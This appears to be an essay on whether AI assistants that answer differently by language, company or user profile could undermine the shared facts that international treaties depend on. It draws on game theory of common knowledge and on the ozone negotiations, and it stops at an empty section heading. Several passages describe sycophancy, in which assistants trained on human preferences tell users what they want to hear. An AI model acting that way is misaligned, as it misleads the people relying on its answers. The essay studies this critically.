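# Personalised AI answers and the shared facts that treaties rely on

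## The worry and what it assumes

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, are consumer systems that answer questions in conversation. Their answers to the same factual question can vary with the language it is asked in, what the system has stored about the person asking, and which company makes the system. International agreements often rest on common factual ground, meaning facts that the parties accept and know each other to accept, such as how many warheads each side holds or how much carbon a country emitted in a given year. Some writers on AI fear that assistants will erode this common ground.

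Suppose an Israeli official and an Egyptian official are preparing for ceasefire talks where the toll of one airstrike is bound to come up. Each asks an AI assistant how many people the strike killed, one in Hebrew and the other in Arabic. The Hebrew answer is 73 and the Arabic answer is 100. Neither official sees the other's answer or any hint that a second figure exists.

The officials are imaginary, but the size of the gap comes from an experiment. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, used automated queries to ask ChatGPT about casualties from specific airstrikes, in Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and in Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish-Kurdish conflict. The estimates were 27 per cent lower (±11 points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

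They tested GPT-3.5, the model that ran ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, so the 27 per cent figure is weak evidence of the size of any gap today. Language still matters in newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models in 112 languages. The score ran from -100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side only) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian side only). It averaged about -70 in Ukrainian and -45 in Russian. The answers leaned towards Ukraine in all 112 languages, which is some way short of two separate realities. Most of the statements also concern blame and justification rather than countable facts such as the number of deaths.

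Officials could plausibly ask such questions. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, reports that diplomats now use AI every day to draft speeches and prepare briefings. It is less clear whether they take contested figures from it.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers (its weights) that produces text piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, distinguishes the model from the product. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Almost any stage of making such a product can introduce differences between the answers two people get.

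Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. What the model can produce about an airstrike therefore depends on what people wrote about it, and people writing in Hebrew and in Arabic may have written different things. The amount of text in each language matters too. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how models credit disputed inventions, points out that some languages supply far more of the training data than others, and that models' factual answers are inconsistent across languages.

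Developers then train the model a second time, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't. This shapes tone, caution and the handling of contested subjects, and it can also reward answers for being agreeable. Everyone who uses the same version of a model gets the results of both stages, and a person who switches to another company's model gets different results. However, *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, found that the language of the prompt moved a model's neutral point about three times as much as the choice of model did.

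The other things that shape an answer are added when someone asks a question. The company adds standing instructions, which the user usually does not see. The system may search the web, and the pages it finds depend on the wording and language of the search. It also uses the conversation so far, which might include an official's ten minutes of complaints about inflated death tolls. It draws on memory too, a stored profile that it builds from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of June 2026, shows two answers to the same question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, the user gets a generic shopping list. With memory, the answer names the user's own camera and housing and recommends one part by its stock number, which is plainly better for buying camera gear. Finally, the system picks its words partly at random, so the same person asking twice can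 get two different numbers.

Everyone who buys Tuesday's edition of a newspaper gets the same casualty figure, knows that other readers got it, and can point to the page. Newspapers in hostile countries have always printed different figures, but an official can buy the other side's paper, and embassies pay people to read it. A search page falls between a newspaper and an AI assistant, because search companies tailor results but the page still shows several sources side by side. Geipel (2025), in *The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security*, argues that such a list at least implies that some accounts may be better than others, whereas an assistant's answer is "singular and oracular" in form. The University of Zurich, where Steinert works, adds that most users would struggle to detect a language bias in a model.

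This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because the Israeli official could retype the question in Arabic in a minute. But the official would first have to suspect there was something to check, and retyping the question would not reproduce what the AI has stored about the Egyptian official or their past conversations.

### Wrong answers, varying answers and fitted answers

People who discuss this subject often conflate error, variation and fitting answers to the user, though the three have different consequences for a treaty. Suppose that the strike in fact killed 100 people.

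If both assistants answer 80, both are wrong, but the officials agree. Such an error can do real harm, because any compensation would fall short by a fifth. The officials still share a figure to work from, at least until somebody counts.

If one assistant answers 73 and the other 100, the difference might be due to chance, and the figures could swap tomorrow. Chance variation does not line up with nationality, and averaging over repeated questions shrinks it, which is one reason to ask many times, as Chupilkin did with ten repetitions of every statement. Or the difference might be systematic, like the casualty gap, with speakers of one language consistently getting the lower number. The answers can also differ without either being wrong. If 73 counts only civilians and 100 counts everyone, both figures are true, but the officials would still misunderstand each other.

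A fitted answer is one that changes to suit the user, based on what the system knows or infers about them. The clearest example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with what it infers the user believes. The language effect can occur without fitting. If an Egyptian scholar of Hebrew and an Israeli soldier type the same Hebrew question, and the system has no memory of either user and no earlier conversation to draw on, they should get the same answer, apart from random variation.

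Much commentary on personalised AI is about fitting answers to individual users, while the casualty and Ukraine results are about language. A guest commentary in VentureBeat on the "personalization of truth" concedes that two users asking the same question may still get similar answers, with most of the difference due to chance. It treats individually tailored conclusions as a future development.

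Variation in AI answers matters for a treaty when it follows the division between the parties. Variation by language often does, roughly, because delegations often work in different languages, but tailoring to the individual may not. A hawk and a dove in the same delegation could get answers that differ more than those given to two cautious lawyers on opposite sides, which would cause more trouble within the delegation than in the negotiation.

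### The argument in four premises

The argument from differing answers to weakened treaties needs four premises:

1. Some treaties depend on facts that the parties hold in common.
2. Assistants answer differently on such facts, along lines that separate the parties.
3. The answers shape the beliefs of people who negotiate, ratify or carry out those treaties.
4. Nothing else restores the shared facts.

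Each premise needs its own test, because the argument fails if any one of them fails. That makes it a demanding argument. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, and treats the four as independent, should give the whole only 24 per cent. (Treaties could still lose their factual footing for other reasons. A failed premise would only clear assistants of the charge.)

The premises also have to be true of the same facts. Some treaties depend on a shared number. An agreement to cut emissions by some percentage, for example, needs a figure for emissions in the baseline year. Assistants diverge on some questions, but these may not be the ones that treaties depend on. One of Chupilkin's statements is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war in Ukraine. A ceasefire need not settle that question, but it would be harder to agree on one without settling where the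 front line runs. A study of opinions about blame does not show whether assistants differ on the line's location.

The worry also assumes that the people who receive misleading answers can influence the treaty. A misled voter can do so only if their opinion reaches someone with a say over it. AI answers may reach those decision-makers more directly through staff work. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes AI agents that read publications and scan media in several languages, then send a diplomat a briefing at seven each morning, tailored to that diplomat's portfolio. If two foreign ministries ran such agents on different models, diverging answers could enter both ministries' papers without any official asking a question.

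The fourth premise may be the hardest to defend, and the opening case shows why. The two officials are about to meet, and within an hour one will say 100, the other will say 73, and both will know they disagree. They might then look for a source that both accept, such as a hospital register or a UN count, or each might conclude that the other is lying. The argument holds only if the second outcome, or something like it, is common.

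### Who has voiced the worry

Most of the people who have raised this worry were thinking about national politics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, contains an early and careful version. In its chapter on misinformation, Nahema Marchal, Gabriel and four co-authors argue that assistants trained on human preferences, and possibly given data about users' behaviour, may learn to tell users what they want to hear, which confirms what they already believed. Across a whole society this could worsen "epistemic fragmentation", a breakdown of shared knowledge in which people hold conflicting pictures of reality and do not engage with each other's beliefs. The chapter goes on to describe harms to democracy, such as less competent citizens and poorer debate. Elsewhere, in a discussion of cooperation, the book treats international deals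 as an opportunity, because assistants might search through far more possible agreements on trade or carbon credits than negotiators could manage face to face.

Two years later, some of the same researchers were less sure what the effect would be. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists "epistemic silos" among the risks of personalised AI, but also the opposite risk, that people who rely on assistants with overlapping training data will come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. If assistants make people's views on the facts that treaties use more alike than they make them different, the second premise fails.

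Other commentators describe the worry more broadly. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu predict that each person will be alone in a private filter bubble and that society will be unable to make good collective decisions. Their example is a fan of Ohio State football. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the word "atomisation" for a similar prospect, in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of a human and an AI, each with its own standards of evidence.

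Only a few writers have applied the worry to relations between countries. Geipel, a professor of defence and strategic studies, describes a scenario called "Competing Realities", in which AI helps governments and activists manufacture rival accounts of a conflict. This prolongs fighting that a good-faith approximation of the truth might have helped to end. But Geipel's immediate concern about losing a "shared fact base" is the resilience of a nation or other community, and the scenarios are meant to provoke thought more than to predict. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, comes closer to the second premise, arguing that as states build national AI models, competing fact-checking systems will generate incompatible truths and undermine "shared factual baselines". This division would follow national borders, as the argument about treaties requires, but the damage Asmolov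 describes is still to citizens and democratic deliberation.

Strachan and Manor (2025) do write about negotiation in *Quantum Mechanics and the Future of Public Diplomacy*, and hold that diplomacy depends on "a shared definition of realities". Their main example is a faked video from May 2025, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, that appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two jets. The video drew nearly a million views before anyone debunked it, and belief in it could have led the Indian public to resist de-escalation. This example concerns forged video on social media, which is a different problem from an assistant's answer to a question.

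Their account of where the shared definition comes from is more useful. Negotiators produce it in private by softening positions that they maintain in public. In 2014, for example, a Russian diplomat could acknowledge in private that "some" Russian troops had crossed into Crimea while Russia publicly denied it. If diplomacy works this way, the parties can start with different facts as long as they can agree on them together, and a public divided over the facts does not by itself mean that a treaty will fail. None of these writers fully explains why such a division would lead to failure.

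## Why it matters that everyone knows the others know

Game theorists and philosophers worked out one possible explanation decades before AI assistants existed. A government usually decides whether to join a pact based on what it expects the other government to do. The other government's choice depends on its own beliefs, including its beliefs about the first. Two governments can therefore both know the correct figure and still fail to act on it, because neither can count on the other knowing it too.

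### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and common p-belief

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them mentions it out loud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

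Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, so the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1969, looked for a single public event that would justify all of them. The event must give everyone reason to believe that it happened, that everyone else has the same reason, and that the fact in question is true. Suppose a UN official reads out a death toll of 100 while the Israeli and Egyptian officials are both at the table. Each hears the figure, sees the other hear it, and can work out any further level if it matters.

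In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann defined the idea mathematically. An event is self-evident if it cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has, and a fact is common knowledge if it follows from a self-evident event that has happened. The reading at the table is self-evident, but an answer on one official's phone is not. Despite its name, common knowledge in Lewis's sense can be false, as Lewis later acknowledged, so the two sides still have the UN figure in common even if it is wrong.

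An old puzzle shows how announcing something everybody already knows can change what people do. Several people eat spareribs, and two of them, Cathy and Mark, get sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everyone can see the others', so everyone at the table knows that at least one person is messy. The cook says so aloud, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy people have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Cathy reasons that if Mark were the only messy one, he would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own. He didn't, so she must be messy too. Mark reasons the same way about her, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, Cathy could have concluded nothing from Mark sitting still.

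Aumann also proved that two rational people who start from the same prior probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge, must have the same estimate. By that theorem, two officials who tell each other their estimates of 73 and 100 should not still disagree when their talks end. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts the theorem but says that real life seldom satisfies its assumptions (*Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Officials of hostile states, for example, rarely start from the same view of each other's honesty.

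Strict common knowledge is also rare, because evidence can be wrong and messages can get lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a weaker notion, common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet developed in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on at every further level. Suppose a monitoring agency emails a bulletin to two governments, and each email independently has a 95 per cent chance of arriving. A government that receives the bulletin is 95 per cent confident that the other has it too. If both receive it, the fact that they both have it is common 0.95-belief.

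Morris and Shin report that, in games with finitely many players and choices, approximate coordination requires common p-belief, and that common p-belief is enough if p is close enough to 1. But it can be insufficient when people choose from a continuous range of actions, which could matter for treaties with adjustable terms. In Morris and Shin's example, people want to match each other's actions. Even if they have common p-belief about which action would be best, with p just below 1, the only equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice) is to do the same thing whatever the facts are.

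### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long chain of private confirmations, unlike a public announcement, can be no better than sending no messages at all.

In the encyclopedia's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever restaurant, A or B, their favourite chef is working in that day. He is at A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49. Each woman gets 2 if they meet where he is and 0 if they meet at the other restaurant. Someone who goes to A alone also gets 0, but someone who goes to B alone loses 4 because of a parking fee. Only Lizzi learns where the chef is, and her computer emails Joanna if and only if he is at B. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, and each message has a small probability ε of failing to arrive. Each woman can see how many messages her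 own computer has sent.

The argument, whose opening steps appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, goes like this:

1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi knows it, sends nothing and goes to A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, either the chef is at A (probability 0.51) or he is at B and Lizzi's message failed (probability 0.49ε). With ε at 1 per cent, she can be about 99 per cent sure that he is at A and that Lizzi is too. She goes to A.
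3. Suppose the chef is at B, and Lizzi has sent her message but received no confirmation. Either her message failed, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation failed. The chance that her own message failed is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message first got through. So Joanna is probably in the position described in step 2, and heading for A. If Lizzi goes to B, she loses 4 with a probability above one half and gains 2 at best otherwise, which averages out below −1. Going to A costs her nothing, so she goes to A.
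4. Suppose Joanna has received the message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. Her confirmation has probably failed, by the same arithmetic, which puts Lizzi in step 3 and on the way to A. Joanna goes to A as well.

The same reasoning applies however many confirmations arrive, so both women go to A even when both know that the chef is at B. Rubinstein thought most people would expect a different outcome.

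Morris and Shin attribute the failure to coordinate to self-interest. They use an older version of the problem, in which two generals must attack together or lose. If both generals can be relied on to follow a fixed plan, a single message is enough for them to attack together nearly every time they should. The plan fails only if each general reconsiders at every stage whether attacking is still wise. Governments are much like generals who reconsider, since nobody can order two of them to carry out a joint plan.

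In the restaurant story, Lizzi could easily solve the problem by phoning Joanna. Negotiators in the same room can also just ask each other, so the game describes the talks themselves poorly. It better describes what happens when the parties are apart, for instance when two ministries are each deciding whether the other has seen the same evidence of a violation.

### Public and private signals

A public signal is information that all parties see and know the others see. An assistant's answer is normally a private signal, meaning that only its recipient sees it, even when two officials happen to get the same words.

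Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 how much this difference can matter. In their games, two players each get a slightly inaccurate private reading of how much cooperation will pay. If the true payoff were common knowledge, both cooperating and both holding back could be stable outcomes. With private readings, only one outcome remains stable, however small the errors, provided that in some extreme cases one choice is best whatever the other player does. The logic resembles the restaurant story. A player whose reading makes cooperation barely worthwhile worries that the other's reading was lower, a player with a slightly better reading worries about that player's worry, and so on for players with higher readings.

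Both players end up making the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to cooperate or not. For example, if a player who cooperates gains 3 when the other does too and loses 2 when the other does not, both cooperate. If the gain is only 1, both hold back.

Morris and Shin applied this reasoning to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998. In such models, a precise enough public signal restores both stable outcomes, so a public report makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

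Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, uses the same theory to argue that personalised media make revolutions less likely. People scrolling through separate feeds cannot see how many others feel as they do, the way a crowd in a city square can, so "a million people can hold the same grievance separately". In the model, replacing public signals with private ones leaves a single equilibrium, in which people revolt only in extreme conditions. Ova derives this result from assumptions and does not test it against any actual protest. The model also replaces public signals entirely, whereas a minister who consults an assistant still watches the news.

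### A pact with numbers

Suppose two governments are deciding whether to join a pact against some danger. A government that joins gains 1 if the other joins and loses 2 if it does not, while one that stays out gains nothing. If a government thinks the other will join with probability p, it expects to gain p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, from joining, so it joins only if p is at least 2/3. Before either receives any information, the danger is equally likely to be real or not, and each plans to join if its information indicates that the danger is real.

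If both sides read the same public report, they always act alike. A side that reads "real" knows that the other will join, whether the report is right 90 per cent of the time or 75 per cent.

Now suppose each side asks its own assistant. Each answer is right with probability q, and the errors are independent. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Because real and unreal are equally likely, a side whose assistant answers "real" should assign this same probability to the other side having received that answer too.

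| Accuracy of each private answer | Chance that the other side has the same answer | Average gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.46 |
| 79% | 67% | about 0 |
| 75% | 62.5% | −0.13 |

The break-even accuracy for private answers is about 79 per cent. Private answers that are right 75 per cent of the time therefore cannot support this plan, although a public report of the same accuracy can. When both assistants answer "real", it is common 0.82-belief that they did so if their accuracy is 90 per cent. At 75 per cent accuracy it is only common 0.625-belief, which is below the 2/3 needed at these stakes.

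This example is flawed because the payoffs do not depend on whether the danger is real. The two sides could ignore their assistants and always join, which is also an equilibrium and gives each side 1 every time. To fix this, suppose a side that joins gains 1 if the other side also joins and the danger is real, and loses 2 otherwise. A side with the answer "real" now needs both its own answer and the other side's to be right, which has probability q². At 75 per cent accuracy that is 0.5625, and no plan that involves joining is an equilibrium. The break-even accuracy rises to about 82 per cent. A public report with 75 per cent accuracy still supports the pact, though the average gain when it reads "real" falls to 0.25.

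In both versions, it is an equilibrium for governments to stay out regardless of the information they receive. A public report is therefore not enough to sustain a pact between governments that expect each other to stay out.

### When both sides use the same model

The worry is strongest if the two sides' errors are independent. Two officials who use the same model are likely to share many of its mistakes, which helps them coordinate even though it makes them less accurate. Suppose the two sides get a single shared answer, right or wrong, with probability c, and otherwise get independent answers. If answers are 75 per cent accurate, the original pact becomes worth joining once c reaches one in nine. The stricter version, where the danger has to be real, becomes worth joining once c reaches five in nine. If assistants move different users towards the same answer, as some evidence suggests,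 c could be well above zero even for officials who use different products.

However, more correlation does not always help. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows this with two depositors deciding whether to pull their money out of a bank. Each gets good, middling or bad news about the bank's health. A depositor with good news stays and one with bad news runs, so the size of the run depends on the depositor with middling news, who will run only if the other is likely enough to run too. If it becomes rarer for one depositor to have bad news while the other has good news, and more common for one to have middling news while the other has good news, their news is more correlated overall. But a depositor with middling news then has more reason to think the other will stay, and so may stay too.

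Basak and colleagues define similarity of information by what each person can infer from their own signal about what the other received. Information becomes more similar if each person, whatever signal they received, thinks it more likely that the other received the same signal and no more likely that the other received any particular different signal, while how often each person gets each signal stays fixed. They prove that, in a broad class of two-choice coordination games, this is exactly the change that makes it easier for everyone to follow the same strategy. It also makes joint mistakes easier. Their motivating case is the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, when many depositors read the same alarming posts on Twitter.

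A shared model helps two delegations if an official who gets the answer "100" has good reason to think the other official got 100 too. The official would need to know which model the other side uses, and in what language. The different casualty estimates in Hebrew and Arabic came from a single model, so two delegations using the same model may still get different errors.

### How people recognise common knowledge

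Real officials do not calculate in this way, and psychologists have tested whether ordinary people are sensitive to common knowledge at all. In a line of experiments that includes work by Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker in 2014, participants imagined themselves in situations such as a stag hunt. Two hunters who cannot talk to each other must each choose between small game, which they can catch alone, and a stag, which takes two. Participants were more willing to go for the stag when they learned of it from a public smoke signal than through a series of one-way messages. However, people might respond to a public signal out of habit, without thinking about what others know.

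In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tried to separate the two. In their first study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version, a car crashes in front of them both while they are watering their garden together. In another, only Edward is in the garden, and Sally learns from her roommate that the crash happened and that Edward saw it. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having increasingly nested thoughts, from "a car crash just happened" to a thought with six layers of one character knowing what the other knows.

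When the event was public, average certainty fell only slightly as the layers of thought increased, from 87.7 per cent for the event itself to 76.2 for two layers, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. Certainty about the layered thoughts was far lower when only one character knew about the other.

The researchers also showed participants a barely readable sentence with 18 layers and asked whether such a belief would be justified no matter how many layers were added. For public events, 63.3 per cent thought so, compared with 23.3 per cent when the information was one-sided. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoon videos of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. The gap was wider, with 89.5 per cent for the public event and 17.5 per cent when each guard saw the spill without seeing the other.

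People seem to infer common knowledge from public events, but they also infer it where it does not exist. When the two guards watched separately, participants still gave certainty ratings of 30 to 36 per cent to layered beliefs that the guards had no grounds for. Two of the three researchers made the same kind of mistake when designing the questions, and the third caught it. An official who reads an assistant's answer might similarly assume that the other side has seen the same figure, and be more surprised or suspicious when the other side turns out to have a different one. However, the samples were small, and the participants were judging fictional characters with nothing at stake. Delegations also have colleagues and time to check their assumptions.

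### Whether coordination needs any of this

In his interview with Pinker, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that models of common knowledge explain how people actually coordinate. Two drivers at a traffic circle exchange a glance and sort out who goes first with one or two steps of "I know that you know", if that. The models also give very different results when their assumptions change slightly, for example when a long series of messages replaces an endless one, but actual coordination is not that fragile.

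Pinker conceded much of this. Most of the time, he said, a conspicuous public signal probably leads to coordination without any chain of reasoning. The drivers' glance is such a signal, because eye contact immediately gives both people common knowledge. People reason about other minds when they are unsure whether the other side received a signal or how it understood the signal, or when they have no way to produce a public one.

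The philosopher Harvey Lederman makes a similar objection to the electronic mail game, arguing that its result depends on the players having common knowledge that both are rational. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B regardless, the two can meet there after a few messages.

Cowen's objection weakens any claim that treaties in general need endless layers of knowledge about what the other side knows. If an inspectorate publishes a figure that both governments have always used, their officials can keep using it without considering what the other side's assistant says. Assistants are still a concern in the cases that Pinker sets apart, where the sides have no conspicuous source in common, or have one but suspect each other of reading it differently.

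People can also build common ground without an announcement, one conversation at a time. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulated a population in which one person at a time offers a piece of information to a neighbour, who accepts or rejects it. Sometimes the whole population settled on the same common ground, and sometimes it split into clusters that each had their own. Splits became more likely as the number of competing versions grew, especially when people could usually see how others responded. When responses often went missing and people took silence for agreement, a large number of versions could leave almost no common ground.

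The simulation contains no AI assistants, and the researchers' example of competing information is slang. But if its result also applies to AI assistants, those that spread ten different death tolls would do more damage than those that repeat one of two official tolls.

### When a public figure does harm

The pact example may make a public report look better than it is. When a report that is 75 per cent accurate classes a threat as real, there is a one in four chance that both governments are joining a pact against a threat that does not exist.

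Morris and Shin showed in 2002 that a poor public signal can leave people worse informed in practice than no public signal. In their model, each person wants an action that fits the facts and also matches what others do. The public signal helps people match each other, so everyone relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. They give it a weight of (1 − γ)/(1 − γr), where γ is the share of the total precision that comes from private information and r is the weight people put on matching each other.

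Suppose private information is nine times as precise as the public report, so that γ is 0.9, and people put 80 per cent of the weight on matching one another. If they cared only about accuracy, they would give the report a weight of 10 per cent, but they give it 36 per cent. The average squared error of their actions is then about 56 per cent larger than it would be without the report.

Whether this counts as harm depends on what one values. Morris and Shin judged the outcome only by how well actions fitted the facts, not by how well people matched each other. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, counts both, and finds that a noisy public signal then helps when everyone's ties to others are equally strong. It can still do damage when a small, tightly connected core strongly influences everyone else. In Murayama's example, Bob and Carol work closely together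 and Ann needs to coordinate with Bob. Bob and Carol overreact to the public signal in order to match each other, and Ann has to follow Bob, so her actions also fit the facts less well. A small state that must coordinate with one of two closely allied powers could be in Ann's position.

Governments sometimes deliberately avoid common knowledge. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Pinker says that everyone knows it has them, and that an official admission would make its Arab rivals feel they had to acquire their own. An assistant could tell each official in the region separately about the weapons without upsetting this arrangement, because none of those answers would be an admission by Israel.

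## Which facts a treaty depends on

The pact in the numerical example depended only on whether a danger was real. Actual agreements depend on many facts, and governments get them from different sources. If an assistant misstates how fast a fish stock is shrinking, a minister could go on believing the error for years, whereas anyone can correct a mistake about which species a treaty covers by opening the treaty.

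An agreement may need six kinds of fact:

1. The extent of the problem. Members of the convention on Atlantic tuna, in force since 1969, agree limits on catches, so they need to know how many fish are left. A standing committee of scientists gives them estimates.
2. Its causes. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003, governments agreed to protect people from smoke in indoor public places because it makes bystanders ill. They wrote that finding into the text.
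3. Its consequences across borders. European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, when sulphur from some countries' chimneys was falling as acid rain on other countries' lakes.
4. The baseline for obligations. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy ozone, governments promised cuts from their 1986 levels.
5. The definitions. The Montreal negotiators also had to agree on what it means for a country to "consume" a chemical that its factories make, ship abroad and sometimes destroy.
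6. The data on compliance. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks, and international inspectors check the declarations.

A treaty's definitions shift obligations from one country to another. The Montreal ozone talks mainly concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as coolants and spray-can propellants. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a study of the talks, records the formula for consumption in the American negotiating position: production, minus exports, plus imports, minus amounts destroyed. A country that makes 100 tonnes, exports 30, imports 10 and destroys 5 has consumed 75. A limit on production alone would count all 100 tonnes against it, including what its customers abroad used. The choice mattered to the European Community, which exported about a third of the CFCs it made.

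Negotiators choose baseline years and definitions, and anyone can later read what they chose. But someone has to find out how large a problem is, what causes it and whom it harms, often before governments have decided whether to negotiate.

### Experts who advise several governments

Few ministers can judge for themselves whether a gas is thinning the ozone layer. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked how governments work out what they want when they don't understand the problem. Part of his answer was that they take advice from epistemic communities, cross-border networks of experts who agree on a problem's causes and remedies.

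By Haas's definition, the members of an epistemic community share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. They don't have to be natural scientists, and the special issue also covers specialists in food aid and nuclear arms control.

The process starts when a government can't reach its goal unless others act too, and only partly knows what any action would lead to. At this point it has little use for raw data. It wants to know how the problem works and what is likely to happen under each policy, and experts can explain this. Ministers use the explanation to decide where their country's interests lie, and can then try to influence other governments. Experts who take posts in ministries and international secretariats may keep their influence for a long time, even after the most powerful states can no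 longer push the rest into cooperating.

Such a network could also ease the coordination problem from game theory. If two governments take advice from members of the same network, each has some reason to expect the other to hear much the same account.

Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve. The special issue includes John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concludes from it that experts could agree only on matters some distance from the main political fights.

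### The ozone negotiations

CFCs do not burn, poison people or corrode metal, and industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Estimates of the damage varied widely, according to *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic* (Özçelik, 2021). The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the loss of ozone at between 3 and 20 per cent. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, maintained that CFCs last only 10 to 20 years in the atmosphere, while the usual estimate was 40 to 150.

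Governments began negotiating over the ozone layer in 1982 and soon split into three camps. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries, wanted a freeze on production and cuts in use. The European Community would accept a freeze on production but wanted stronger evidence before going further. Developing countries worried about their economic growth and asked for money and technology. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, the parties agreed that the ozone layer needed protection but committed to little beyond doing more research and sharing the results.

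Governments went much further in Montreal in September 1987, agreeing to cut five CFCs in stages to half their 1986 levels and to freeze three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. The parties also agreed to review the science every four years, after which two-thirds of them could adjust the limits.

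Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials influenced the timing and strictness of these controls. His evidence comes from more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and from the files of the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme. Members of the community gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Most importantly, they influenced the United States and DuPont, whose actions changed the situation for every other government and company.

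It is hard to say how much of this was due to knowledge. A chart of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and other scientists, but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American delegation. The United States made 34 per cent of the world's CFCs and used 29 per cent. When a country with such a large share changes its position, others may follow whether or not they believe its scientists.

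### Litfin's objection

Another political scientist, Karen Litfin, set out to apply Haas's theory to the ozone case but found that her evidence did not support it. Parson (1997) reviews the resulting book, *Ozone Discourses* (1994), in *International Environmental Negotiations*. Litfin argues that the scientists had not fully agreed by 1987, and that what they did agree on was not enough to determine what governments should do. To recommend a cut based on atmospheric chemistry, somebody had to assume how fast CFC use would grow. According to Haas's notes, projections that assumed growth of 2.5 per cent a year gave health effects 90 per cent greater than those that assumed 1.2 per cent.

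Litfin calls the people who turned the science into policy arguments "knowledge brokers". They were technically trained officials in fairly junior posts, and in her account they inevitably bent the findings towards political ends. In 1986 the debate shifted to what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. Litfin considers this a turning point, although the change was in how people framed the evidence.

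In May 1985, two months after the Vienna signing, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues reported the ozone hole, a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had reliably traced the hole to CFCs by the time of the Montreal talks, and the negotiators claimed to be ignoring it. Litfin thinks it mattered anyway, because it made alarming interpretations of the other evidence easier to accept.

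Parson sees her main contribution as negative, showing that science was less dominant and less clear-cut than others had claimed. She does not offer a rival hypothesis or test other explanations. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) also describes the scientific proof as inconclusive at the time, and attributes the two ozone agreements to precaution.

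The ozone treaty is often cited as an example of science leading to cooperation. If, as this objection holds, its parties reached agreement without shared facts, then the first premise of the argument for worrying about AI assistants is in doubt.

### Ozone and forests

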